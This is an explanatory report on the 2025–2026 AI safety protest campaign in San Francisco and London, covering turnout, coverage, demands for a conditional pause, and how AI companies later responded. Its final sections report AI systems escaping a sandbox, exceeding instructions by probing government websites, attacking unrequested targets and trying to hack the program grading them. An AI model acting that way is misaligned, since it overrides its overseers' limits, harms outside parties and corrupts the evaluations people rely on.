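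Much of Mehta's post is addressed to employees of the companies on the route. Trazzi had been thinking about employees since September 2025, when he expected a hunger striker at Anthropic's door to start arguments among the staff. Mehta wanted them to join the march because they can credibly claim to understand what the companies are building, which a nurse or an artist cannot. To employees who feared for their careers, Mehta suggested agreeing with colleagues to come only if the others came too, because a story about ten employees at a march would not single out any one of them. Mehta wrote this nearly four months after the first march, so it is better evidence of how the campaign came to defend marching than of why it started marching.

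### The reasons that events suggest

The most obvious unstated reason for the move to marches is the physical toll of fasting. Trazzi fainted within a week, so he could not have repeated the fast often. Reporters would have compared a short second fast with Reichstadter's 30 days, and a long one might have done Trazzi lasting harm. A march takes an afternoon, and Trazzi's group called two more for July and September 2026.

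Few people were willing to fast, and only four men did so in September 2025. Sympathisers who wanted to do more than encourage them had few choices short of giving up food themselves, and a march was easier to join.

Hassabis's answer may have affected the campaign's method as well as its targets. A hunger striker can sit outside only one office at a time, and the campaign now wanted to address three chief executives. Under the organisers' original timetable, marchers would gather at Anthropic at noon, leave for OpenAI at one o'clock and for xAI at two. The organisers could also invite people in San Francisco who were already interested in AI safety. Mox, a shared workspace used by people in the field, hosts meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog that advertised the march in *Open Thread 424*.

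Trazzi could also have waited for a larger crowd, but he set no threshold and marched with the people he could get. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a ban on superintelligence, invites people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty. The march will happen only if 100,000 people sign up. The page's designer wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that it was "not obvious that small protests do anything". The pledge works like the conditional pause, since nobody who signs risks marching with only a few hundred others. But a high threshold may never be reached. The site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page showed 1,056 pledges in May 2026, about 1% of the target.

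### The London march of 28 February 2026

Three weeks before the San Francisco march, campaigners held a similar one in London. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched around King's Cross, starting outside OpenAI's offices and going on to Meta's and Google's. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm AI products already do to people, and other organisations. The marchers demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international rules. PauseAI pointed out that Hassabis had already backed a pause in principle, and the marchers called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same.

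This was almost the same argument as in Trazzi's invitation, except that the London marchers wanted chief executives to *support* a pause, while the San Francisco organisers wanted them to *commit* their companies to one. Hassabis's answer to Chang fits the London demand better.

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports a higher count, from the organisers, of up to 500 people. One participant later wrote that they guessed about 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because PauseAI had good reason to publish the largest number it could defend.

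The same participant had mixed feelings about going. They expected superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone built it, but were otherwise optimistic about AI. They agreed with the demand and enjoyed walking among people who shared it. But they thought most of the speeches attacked big technology companies in general, and that the danger of extinction got lost among complaints about monopolies and nuclear power for data centres. At the discussion after the march, half the people at their table worried mainly about extinction, but the person who summed up mentioned it only as the first item on a long list. The participant thought they might join another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held with a partner they disliked.

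Other attendees were happier with the march. One guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought about three people for every one who came through PauseAI. If so, only about 75 of 300 marchers came through PauseAI, even though the march carried its demand. PauseAI could hardly have drawn a crowd that size without its partners, so it could not expect their speakers to talk mainly about extinction.

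Trazzi's group had already announced the date of its own march, so he did not get the idea from London. But the London march showed that a few hundred people would turn out for this kind of demand if the organisers accepted allies with other complaints.

### The protest at OpenAI over military AI

On Tuesday 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as the American military's main supplier of AI, after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over contract terms meant to stop its models being used for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The protest was spontaneous and linked to QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT. Platformer illustrated its report with photographs that Trazzi had posted on X, so he was probably there.

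The protesters had little in common beyond their anger at OpenAI. Some were worried about data centres' use of water and electricity, some about billionaires, and one about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor who thinks AI could cause human extinction, told the crowd, "It will kill everybody," and said he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition". The reporter described the group as "maybe the first draft of one".

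The protest showed that people in the city would come out against an AI company at short notice. But several protesters said they were loyal users of Claude, and Trazzi's march was to begin with a rally outside Anthropic. People who had come to support Anthropic against the Pentagon might not want to protest against the company less than three weeks later. QuitGPT joined anyway, and Trazzi listed its representatives in his coalition for 21 March.

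### Stop AI and Reichstadter after the fasts

Stop AI had been protesting outside OpenAI since 2024, but that winter it was in no position to lead a larger campaign. In the autumn its members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because he had found that people who got too scared "just kind of shut down". According to Morgan, Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the change and stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He later asked for access to the group's money, and when the group refused, he struck Hall several times. Hall said Kirchner had told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him.

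He then disappeared. On 21 November he missed a court hearing and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. KQED reports that OpenAI locked down its offices the same day after threats that the authorities believed he had made. Members of Stop AI, one of whom had warned the police about him, said they knew of no specific threat. People who knew Kirchner, who was 27, said he was under great strain and terrified that AI would harm his sister. He was still missing when Morgan's article appeared in late February.

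Stop AI publicly restated its commitment to nonviolence, and for its last event of 2025 it held a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of everyone, including people who work at AI companies. Experienced activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion began mentoring its organisers. In April 2026 Valerie Sizemore, by then one of five co-leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organising had become more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Her remark is a good argument for marches, but she was speaking for Stop AI, and Trazzi did not cite the group's troubles when he announced his own protest. His organisers promised a nonviolent march in both versions of the invitation, as organisers of lawful marches usually do.

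Reichstadter, meanwhile, went back to civil disobedience. During his solitary fast, he had already cited a mass protest as a model. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he recalled the 1963 children's civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, in which, he said, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren. The Birmingham marchers put pressure on the city by going to jail in large numbers, which nobody planned to do in San Francisco in March 2026.

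On 3 December Reichstadter announced that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had ordered him to stay away from its premises. Police arrested him there the next day, and on Friday 5 December he was still in jail without bond. He had been due to stand trial that Friday with Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, for blocking OpenAI's doors, but the court had postponed the trial to 29 January. The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted to use the trial to tell a jury about the danger of extinction. Reichstadter later told Morgan that he was looking for people "who are willing to push back" and was not necessarily trying to reach everybody.

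He did not see marching as competing with what he was doing. The organisers of the film's January premiere advertised him and Trazzi as the speakers who would take questions afterwards, and Futurism reports that he joined the march on 21 March.

### What a fast and a march each show

A hunger striker shows how much one person will endure for a cause. An executive or politician who wants to know how widely people share a view will learn much more from a march, because it shows how many people care enough to give up an afternoon.

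A march can reveal more about a movement's size than a hunger strike can, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each committed supporter of a cause has a 1% chance of going on hunger strike. If the cause has 100 such supporters, the chance that at least one of them fasts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it has 1,000, a fast is almost certain. Knowing that someone is fasting therefore does little to show which size the movement is. A march of 200 people rules out the smaller number if all the marchers support the cause, but in London many may have come for other reasons.

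Mehta's reading list includes *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, in which LaGina Gause argues that legislators respond more when people with few resources protest at great personal sacrifice. Her argument favours fasts over marches, though it is about legislators, not chief executives. Mehta also lists *Twitter and Tear Gas*, in which Zeynep Tufekci warns that the size of a march may hide how little organisation is behind it, because people can now use the internet to assemble a huge crowd without first building an organisation. Mehta was especially keen for employees to join the march because an employee who marches past their own office takes a personal risk as well as adding to the numbers.

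The change of tactic also made the demand harder to use. In 2025 Trazzi had made the proposed pause conditional so that Hassabis could accept it. A march organiser also has to attract a crowd, and a conditional demand is hard to chant. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands like this one "can only rally so many people". Trazzi recommended the article when he announced the July march, so he evidently took the problem seriously.

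Hunger strikes also continued after the marches began. On 23 November 2026 someone using the name Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a new hunger strike outside Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop working on self-improving AI, to stop training and developing AI altogether, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Like Reichstadter, Callender wanted Anthropic to stop without waiting for its rivals. Several people joined the fast on Thanksgiving.

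Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A march is more open to this criticism than a fast, because an onlooker may wonder why people who expect everyone to die are protesting for only one Saturday afternoon. The marchers can answer that a drastic act is worth the sacrifice only if it works better than a milder one, which was Samin's objection to the fasts.

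## Organising the march of 21 March 2026

The organisers chose a Saturday, when people with jobs could come but few of the companies' employees would be at work to see the march. The programme lasted four hours and included speeches outside all three companies' offices.

### The route, the groups and the speeches

Stop The AI Race called people to a rally at noon outside Anthropic's headquarters, where Reichstadter had fasted, with speeches from 1 pm. At 1:30 pm the marchers would walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay for more speeches. At 2:45 pm they would head west to xAI's office on 18th Street for a few short speeches, and they would finish at 4 pm with a celebration in Dolores Park. The first timetable ended an hour earlier and did not mention speeches.

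Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had told readers in *Open Thread 424* that the demand was reasonable, but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would probably be more useful for raising awareness than as a plan. He still joined the march, and in *Open Thread 428* he recalled walking thirty minutes to OpenAI and another forty to xAI, with a friendly police escort that let the marchers use the street.

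The two chants he remembered were rhymes about Orwell and the surveillance state. Surveillance had been an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that month, and it is easier to write a rhyming chant about surveillance than about a conditional pause. Someone also tried chanting "You will not replace us!", perhaps thinking of jobs, but white nationalists had chanted the same words in Charlottesville in 2017, and the other marchers shushed them.

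Two days before the march, Trazzi listed a coalition that included PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First, a political advocacy group. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attended, as did David Krueger of Evitable, a new nonprofit that he runs. Stop AI took part despite its old dispute with PauseAI over breaking the law. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave a speech, and Reichstadter was among the marchers. The conditional demand was mild enough that people who disagreed about tactics and the length of a ban could support it.

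Krueger (2026), one of the speakers, gives the fullest account of the speeches in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. He thought the best speech was by Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, who had come straight from his son's birthday party. Fithian was visibly moved as he talked about the possibility that his children would have no future. He imagined telling his son, years later, about the grown-ups who had come out to protest so that the boy could grow up.

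Krueger, distracted at first by a man shouting nearby, spoke about refusing to accept the unacceptable and about what he called the lie that AI is inevitable. His organisation, Evitable, takes its name from the same idea and describes its core message as "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". In January, Krueger had argued in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that all other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

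Soares is the institute's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He discussed the book at Harvard nine days before the march. It argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, according to Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026). His appearance at a street protest was a departure for the institute, which, according to Transformer, had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction.

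Krueger's summary of the demand differs from the official one in the invitation, which did not mention governments. He wrote that the marchers wanted the chief executives to say that AI was moving too fast, that they wanted to stop, and that they would gladly do so if governments could solve the coordination problem. His version is closer to what Samin had recommended during the fasts and suggests that some marchers saw the conditional promise mainly as a way to get governments involved.

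### How many people marched

The local television station ABC7 reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic (Campbell, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, 2026). Trazzi posted the next day that nearly 200 people had marched (reproduced in exchange4media, *‘Stop the AI Race’*, 2026). Krueger remembered about 150, and the event page lists 189. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

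| Figure | Source | What it probably measures |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Stop The AI Race, about February | Early registrations |
| About 140 | Trazzi, 19 March | Registrations two days before the march |
| 189 | Stop The AI Race, after the march | Everyone who had registered on that page |
| "Dozens" | Campbell | The crowd outside Anthropic |
| "Nearly 200" | Trazzi's post of 22 March, in exchange4media | The whole march, by the organiser's estimate |
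| About 150 | Krueger, two weeks later | The whole march, from memory |

The figure of 189 comes from a registration counter, not a head count. The page reads "189 Went", but before the march the same counter read "38 Going", so the website probably just changed the word once the date had passed. Some of the 189 will have stayed at home, and other people came without registering there, since the organisers also offered anonymous registration on another site. If a third of the 189 did not come, 126 did, and another 24 people would bring the total to Krueger's figure of 150, or another 74 to 200.

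Trazzi's "nearly 200" could also be 189 rounded up. He may have counted the crowd, but if he took the number from the page, the two figures have the same source. Krueger's estimate is rougher, and he wrote it down later. He recalled about fifty marchers celebrating with him in Dolores Park and another hundred or so who had been on the march. But he was a speaker writing in praise of the event, so he had no reason to understate the turnout.

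Reporters write "dozens" when a crowd is clearly not in the hundreds and nobody has counted it. The word may have been right for Howard Street when the camera crew was there, particularly if some people arrived later for the speeches. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and said it would have fitted comfortably into two carriages of a local train.

Later reports add little, because most of them copied one of these numbers. The number that appears most often is therefore not necessarily the most reliable. Futurism wrote "nearly 200". *Stop the AI Race* (2026), from India's Republic World, gave "dozens". Mudgal (2026), in *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US*, condensed the Republic World story for a news app and changed "dozens" to "hundreds".

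The best single estimate of attendance is about 150, and 200 is probably close to the upper limit. A count also depends on whether it covers the busiest moment or everyone who came at any time. For the London march in February, for example, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives 300 at the peak and 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed.

### Whether it was the largest AI safety protest in US history

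Before the march, Trazzi predicted that it would be the biggest AI safety protest yet in the United States, and afterwards he said that it had been. The claim would not have held worldwide, because PauseAI had drawn more than 300 people in London three weeks earlier.

The American record for an AI safety protest was low. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, advertised an earlier attempt to set it, and one person who went reported that 30 to 40 people had shown up. Hunter (2026), a photographer at the protest over military AI outside OpenAI on 3 March 2026, put attendance there at about a hundred in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01*, while Platformer reported three dozen. Even the lowest plausible figure for Trazzi's march, somewhere above a hundred, is larger than any of these.

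The next comparable event, a PauseAI US rally in front of the Capitol in Washington on 13 April, was smaller than the march, with close to 100 participants according to De Simone in *A future worth fighting for*. The march's attendance record probably lasted until 11 July, when Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds had joined the organisers' next march in San Francisco.

The claim depends on the words "AI safety". Krueger made it in his title but added in a footnote that people had probably held larger protests against AI, or related things such as data centres, for other reasons. He was very likely right. A month before the San Francisco march, *Rage against the machine* (Wang, 2026) reported that five residents of Monterey Park, a small city east of Los Angeles, had begun a campaign against a proposed data centre the size of four football fields. Their teach-in and rally drew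 hundreds of people, and the campaign won.

Evitable helped publish a survey of this opposition. OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) reports that the survey found 268 local groups organising on Facebook, with more than 360,000 people across 37 states, four times as many as in December 2025. Joining a Facebook group takes much less effort than marching, and some people may belong to several groups. But if only one member in a thousand turned out, the crowd would be 360 people, about twice the number on 21 March.

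Trazzi's claim is true of protests mainly about the danger of advanced AI, and probably false of protests against AI in general. He did say "AI Safety", but readers who didn't know how small the earlier protests were could easily think the march was bigger than it was.

### Who came and what brought them

Krueger thought most of the marchers believed that AI was quite likely to escape control and kill everyone. He was impressed that the organisers had drawn them, because such people had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. He was not sure why they had come this time, but guessed that it was because of timing and branding. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of his essay said that seeing Krueger's name on the list of speakers had helped persuade them to come.

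Transformer described the crowd as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. Many of their signs would have meant little to a passer-by. One called for a pause from anyone not "consistently candid", a phrase from the OpenAI board's statement when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Another read "you wouldn't download the torment nexus", which combines an old anti-piracy advertisement with a joke about technology companies building what a novelist warned against. Others were simpler, such as "Your safety plan will fail".

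The organisers had handed out flyers, but Krueger concluded that virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going. He compared it to filling a local bar for a friend's band, where a poster does not bring in strangers. He had no survey to support this, and as a speaker he would mostly have met people who knew him or his friends. His conclusion does fit the reports of the 2023 protest, where the participant who counted 30 to 40 people already knew about 80% of them from the Bay Area's AI safety circles.

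Growth by personal invitation depends on how many people each newcomer brings. If 150 marchers bring 75 friends to the next march, and each later group of newcomers also brings half its own number, attendance levels off at about 300 even if nobody drops out. It keeps growing only if each newcomer brings, on average, at least one more person. That is hard to keep up in a small community, where marchers often have the same friends and the organisers soon run out of new people to ask.

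Krueger hoped to reach beyond friends of friends to the friends of those people, and eventually to the millions of Americans who worry that AI is moving too fast. People along the route had honked and cheered. In Dolores Park he saw hundreds of people relaxing, many more than had marched, and thought the problem was getting people to join in, not that they disagreed. The 2023 protesters also got honks, and about a quarter of the groups walking past took their flyers, yet the person who reported this did not think the campaign had started a protest movement outside its own circles.

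Another way to grow is to work with groups that already have members, as the London organisers did. Alex McCoy of Humans First, one of the groups in Trazzi's coalition, told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technology workers would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expected the protests that mattered to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The turnout on 21 March is consistent with his view, since a march about extinction with well-known speakers drew at most about 200 people in a city full of people who work on AI. The organisers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, because they recruited 13 groups for the July march.

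### The coverage and the companies' silence

The local news site SFist (2026) previewed the march the day before. It quoted the demand accurately but complained that the organisers had not been explicit about what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. The complaint was fair, because neither version of the invitation explained this. SFist also compared the march to the early 2010s protests in San Francisco against technology workers' private commuter buses, which had become a symbol of rising rents.

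Reporters described the demand more accurately than they had in September. Campbell told ABC7's viewers that the group wanted a conditional commitment, and exchange4media used the subheading "A conditional pause, not a complete halt". Futurism wrongly reported that protesters had called for "a complete stop to AI development". Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026), published beforehand, presented the march as the expected climax of the campaign against OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but the crowd gathered outside Anthropic.

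Transformer found AI-generated reports of the march with a picture of a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman shouting into a megaphone, in front of a banner about saving jobs. The real march was smaller and less colourful, and its demand was not about jobs.

The organisers had asked each chief executive a simple question: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?" The companies did not respond when the news site Decrypt asked them for comment, though this reveals little about what the executives think. Any chief executive who answered the question would have either made a promise that could be quoted back at him later or looked reckless. Because the crowd was so small, the companies risked very little by staying silent.

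Campbell gave about half of the ABC7 report on the march to a framework for AI legislation that the White House had published that week. President Trump wanted Congress to strengthen protections for children, limit the liability of AI companies and replace state rules with a national policy. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University compared the plan to Section 230, the law that shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has backed laws requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, said that Trump was not interested in a smart policy that assessed the risks.

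The framework was unrelated to the march, but it affected the campaign's prospects. If the federal government was moving towards lighter rules, it made sense to ask the companies directly. Lighter rules would also make a lasting pause less likely, since such a pause would need government enforcement.

### The objection from foreign competition

Critics of a slowdown in the United States say it would help rivals abroad, above all in China, catch up or take the lead. Trazzi's answer was that the pause was conditional, so no American company would have to stop until the Chinese companies stopped too. Stop The AI Race wrote in its first invitation that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action". On the day of the march, Trazzi told Campbell that he thought "we can enforce this pausing of AI" once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause.

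This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the marchers wanted America to stop alone. SFist objected instead that getting every Chinese company to agree "seems impossible". If so, the promises would never take effect, as Samin had warned during the fasts. Trazzi also used the word "enforce", but an agreement among chief executives gives nobody the power to inspect a data centre in another country.

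Chinese companies would have a particular reason to refuse a freeze. By Hassabis's estimate the best of them might be close behind, and any that expected to catch up would lose the chance. A company that expected to fall further behind, perhaps because it could not buy enough chips, might welcome a freeze. The marchers had no obvious way to influence what Chinese companies chose, since all three offices on their route belonged to American companies. They could reply that nobody will learn what the Chinese would accept until somebody makes them an offer, and that a public promise from Altman, Amodei and Musk would be a start.

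The objection came up again in July, in response to the AI employees' letter to Washington. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who saw no reason for China to hold back just because American laboratories did. The employees had partly conceded this in saying that no company or country would slow down alone.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) questions an assumption behind all of this, that it is good to be first. She argues that even a purely self-interested country would not clearly benefit from going fast. As her title suggests, the prize may harm whoever wins it. If so, an American company that stopped would give up much less than Catalini's objection implies. This argument will persuade only people who already think the danger is serious. It also supports Reichstadter's demand better than Trazzi's,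 because a company that gains nothing by winning has little reason to wait for its rivals before it stops.

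## Judging whether the protests changed anything

By December 2026, fifteen months after Reichstadter began his fast, no chief executive had made the promise Trazzi wanted, and the industry had not paused. Yet Amodei, Altman and Musk, whom the March protesters addressed, had all publicly backed slowing AI development. The organisers also gained some of the attention, recruits and pressure from employees they had hoped for. But the same months brought startling advances in AI and a serious security breach, which are strong alternative explanations for these changes.

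### Turnout after March

Stop the AI Race drew its largest crowd on Saturday 11 July, when perhaps 400 people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter reported hundreds, and Sloan "low hundreds". Four days earlier, Trazzi had expected about 200. He also quoted Scott Alexander's estimate that half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups opposed to things like data centres. If that was true on the day, the AI safety half numbered about 200, not many more than in March, and most of the growth came from the new partners.

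The next protest, on Thursday 17 September, was much smaller. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people turned out. Trazzi had announced the protest less than two days before, for nine o'clock on a working day, so the low turnout is weak evidence that support had fallen. It does suggest that the group could not yet draw a crowd at short notice, even in a week when the heads of the companies were asking for a slowdown.

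On 20 October the group joined a national walkout as one of 18 partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, had launched in August. Activists rallied in 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026)). Dozens of students walked out at one campus in New York State, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If two dozen was typical, about 1,200 people took part across the country. That would be three times the July crowd, though Trazzi's group could take credit for only a small share of the turnout.

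Critics took the small numbers as proof that few people cared. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described the September protesters as "a small but vocal contingent". She was right about the size, but her title's claim that the panic is manufactured is weaker. Sloan, who supported the July march, also wondered who had paid for its marching band, and it is reasonable to ask who funds a campaign. But spending on props is poor evidence that the marchers were insincere, and a turnout of two dozen people counts against the idea that someone paid for a crowd.

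Another version of the charge is that companies invented the talk of extinction to promote their products. Krueger, who spoke at the March protest, called this "demonstrably false" in testimony published by openparliament.ca, a site that covers Canada's parliament. He pointed out that the concerns predate Anthropic and OpenAI by decades, but allowed that executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

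### How the campaign's aims changed

In July, Trazzi said his aim had moved from persuading chief executives towards making the issue more important to the public. This fits the change from fasts to marches, and it was probably realistic after nearly a year of asking. The new aim also makes the campaign harder to judge. Anyone can check whether Hassabis has made a statement, but public concern about AI was rising for many reasons, and a few hundred marchers could have added a little to it or nothing.

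Trazzi still held to the original demand. On the campaign's website, he complained that what chief executives "expect" to do is not a commitment. Anthropic's research institute had used "expect" in June about joining a verified pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* went further and warned campaigners not to count deliberately vague statements as wins.

A reader commenting on *You should come to the AI protest* wanted each company to promise to stop developing more powerful AI once every major company had made the same promise. The pause would then start when the last company signed, with no further negotiation. The wording matters because if companies only stated expectations, none would know when the others were bound, and the pause could never start.

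Events in the autumn supported Trazzi's complaint. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. If everyone else verifiably stopped, as Anthropic's June condition required, that would answer only the first of these reasons. Anthropic could therefore drop the expectation it stated in June without breaking any promise.

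The September protest asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Trazzi noted that Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention and that Washington had not responded. The new demand was closer to Reichstadter's than to Trazzi's own, since local companies would have had to stop even if their rivals did not. It would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, but not DeepMind's researchers in London or any company in China. A city also has little power over training runs in data centres elsewhere. The demand was an easy way to seek a hearing from politicians, but it dropped the condition that rivals also stop, which Trazzi had always used to answer the objection about China.

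### What the companies offered

The shift in the industry became clear on 28 July with the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Next Web counted 1,134 signatories at the launch, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don’t want a pause" but want the option of one.

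The letter was also less of a revolt than its many employee signatures suggest. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

OpenAI then paused training twice, though nobody had made it promise to. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In late September it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as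 the second halt in three months but dated the first to July.

These pauses were real, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, so in that respect it did more than Trazzi had asked. But the company itself chose when to resume and made no promise about what it would do if everyone else stopped. The pauses most resemble those that Anthropic's policy required until February 2026 whenever its safeguards fell behind.

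Amodei published his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, between those two reports. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). The marchers had wanted Amodei to promise a halt, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

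In a more detailed plan in November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

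Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. The delay is less substantial at that rate, since work that used to take 52 weeks would take 26, or 32 with the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example of safety, and called that example "woefully inadequate".

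On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

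Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That goes beyond a conditional pause, which could end after a month. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and did not set the first limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named nobody to check compliance and no penalty for companies that broke the rules. The marchers' demand had some of the same gaps, but it did specify that development would stop once its condition was met.

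| Date in 2026 | Statement or act | Would frontier development stop? | On what condition? | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The marchers' demand | Yes | Every other laboratory stops | A public commitment |
| June | Anthropic's research institute | It would slow or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do so | An expectation |
| July | Employees' letter | No | None | A request for tools |
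| August and September | OpenAI's training pauses | Yes, for its own latest models | OpenAI lacks confidence in its safeguards | Done, but temporary |
| September | Amodei's call | No, it would slow | Agreement among companies, then governments | Firm only on evaluators |
| November | Amodei's plan | No, it would slow | Congress passes a law | A proposal, with some voluntary steps |
| November | Altman and Brockman's proposal | Only at limits not yet set | A company cannot show adequate safeguards | A proposal |

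None of these matches the demand. Anthropic's June statement comes closest in form, and OpenAI's pauses in substance. The federal government offered the marchers less. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Whether the protests caused the shift

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was protest. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of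 agents could take over the whole internet.

His silence about the protests is only weak evidence that they didn't influence him, because executives seldom credit protesters. If someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the protests influenced him, and that he would have admitted it in print one time in ten if they had, his silence lowers that chance only to about 18%. The stronger evidence against their influence is that his two stated reasons would be enough without it.

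Other people in the industry gave similar reasons. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. Matthew Rahtz of Google commented on the employees' letter that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years of testing AI capabilities. The break-in cannot explain Anthropic's June statement, which came first. But that statement was a response to how fast AI was improving, so advances in capability account for both.

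Pressure from staff is a third explanation. In the four days before Amodei's September essay, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we need to slow down". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Trazzi could fairly say that he had hoped to start this kind of argument inside the companies since 2025. But the protests deserve credit for this pressure only if they helped prompt these employees to speak out, and all three had reason for alarm from their direct knowledge of the technology.

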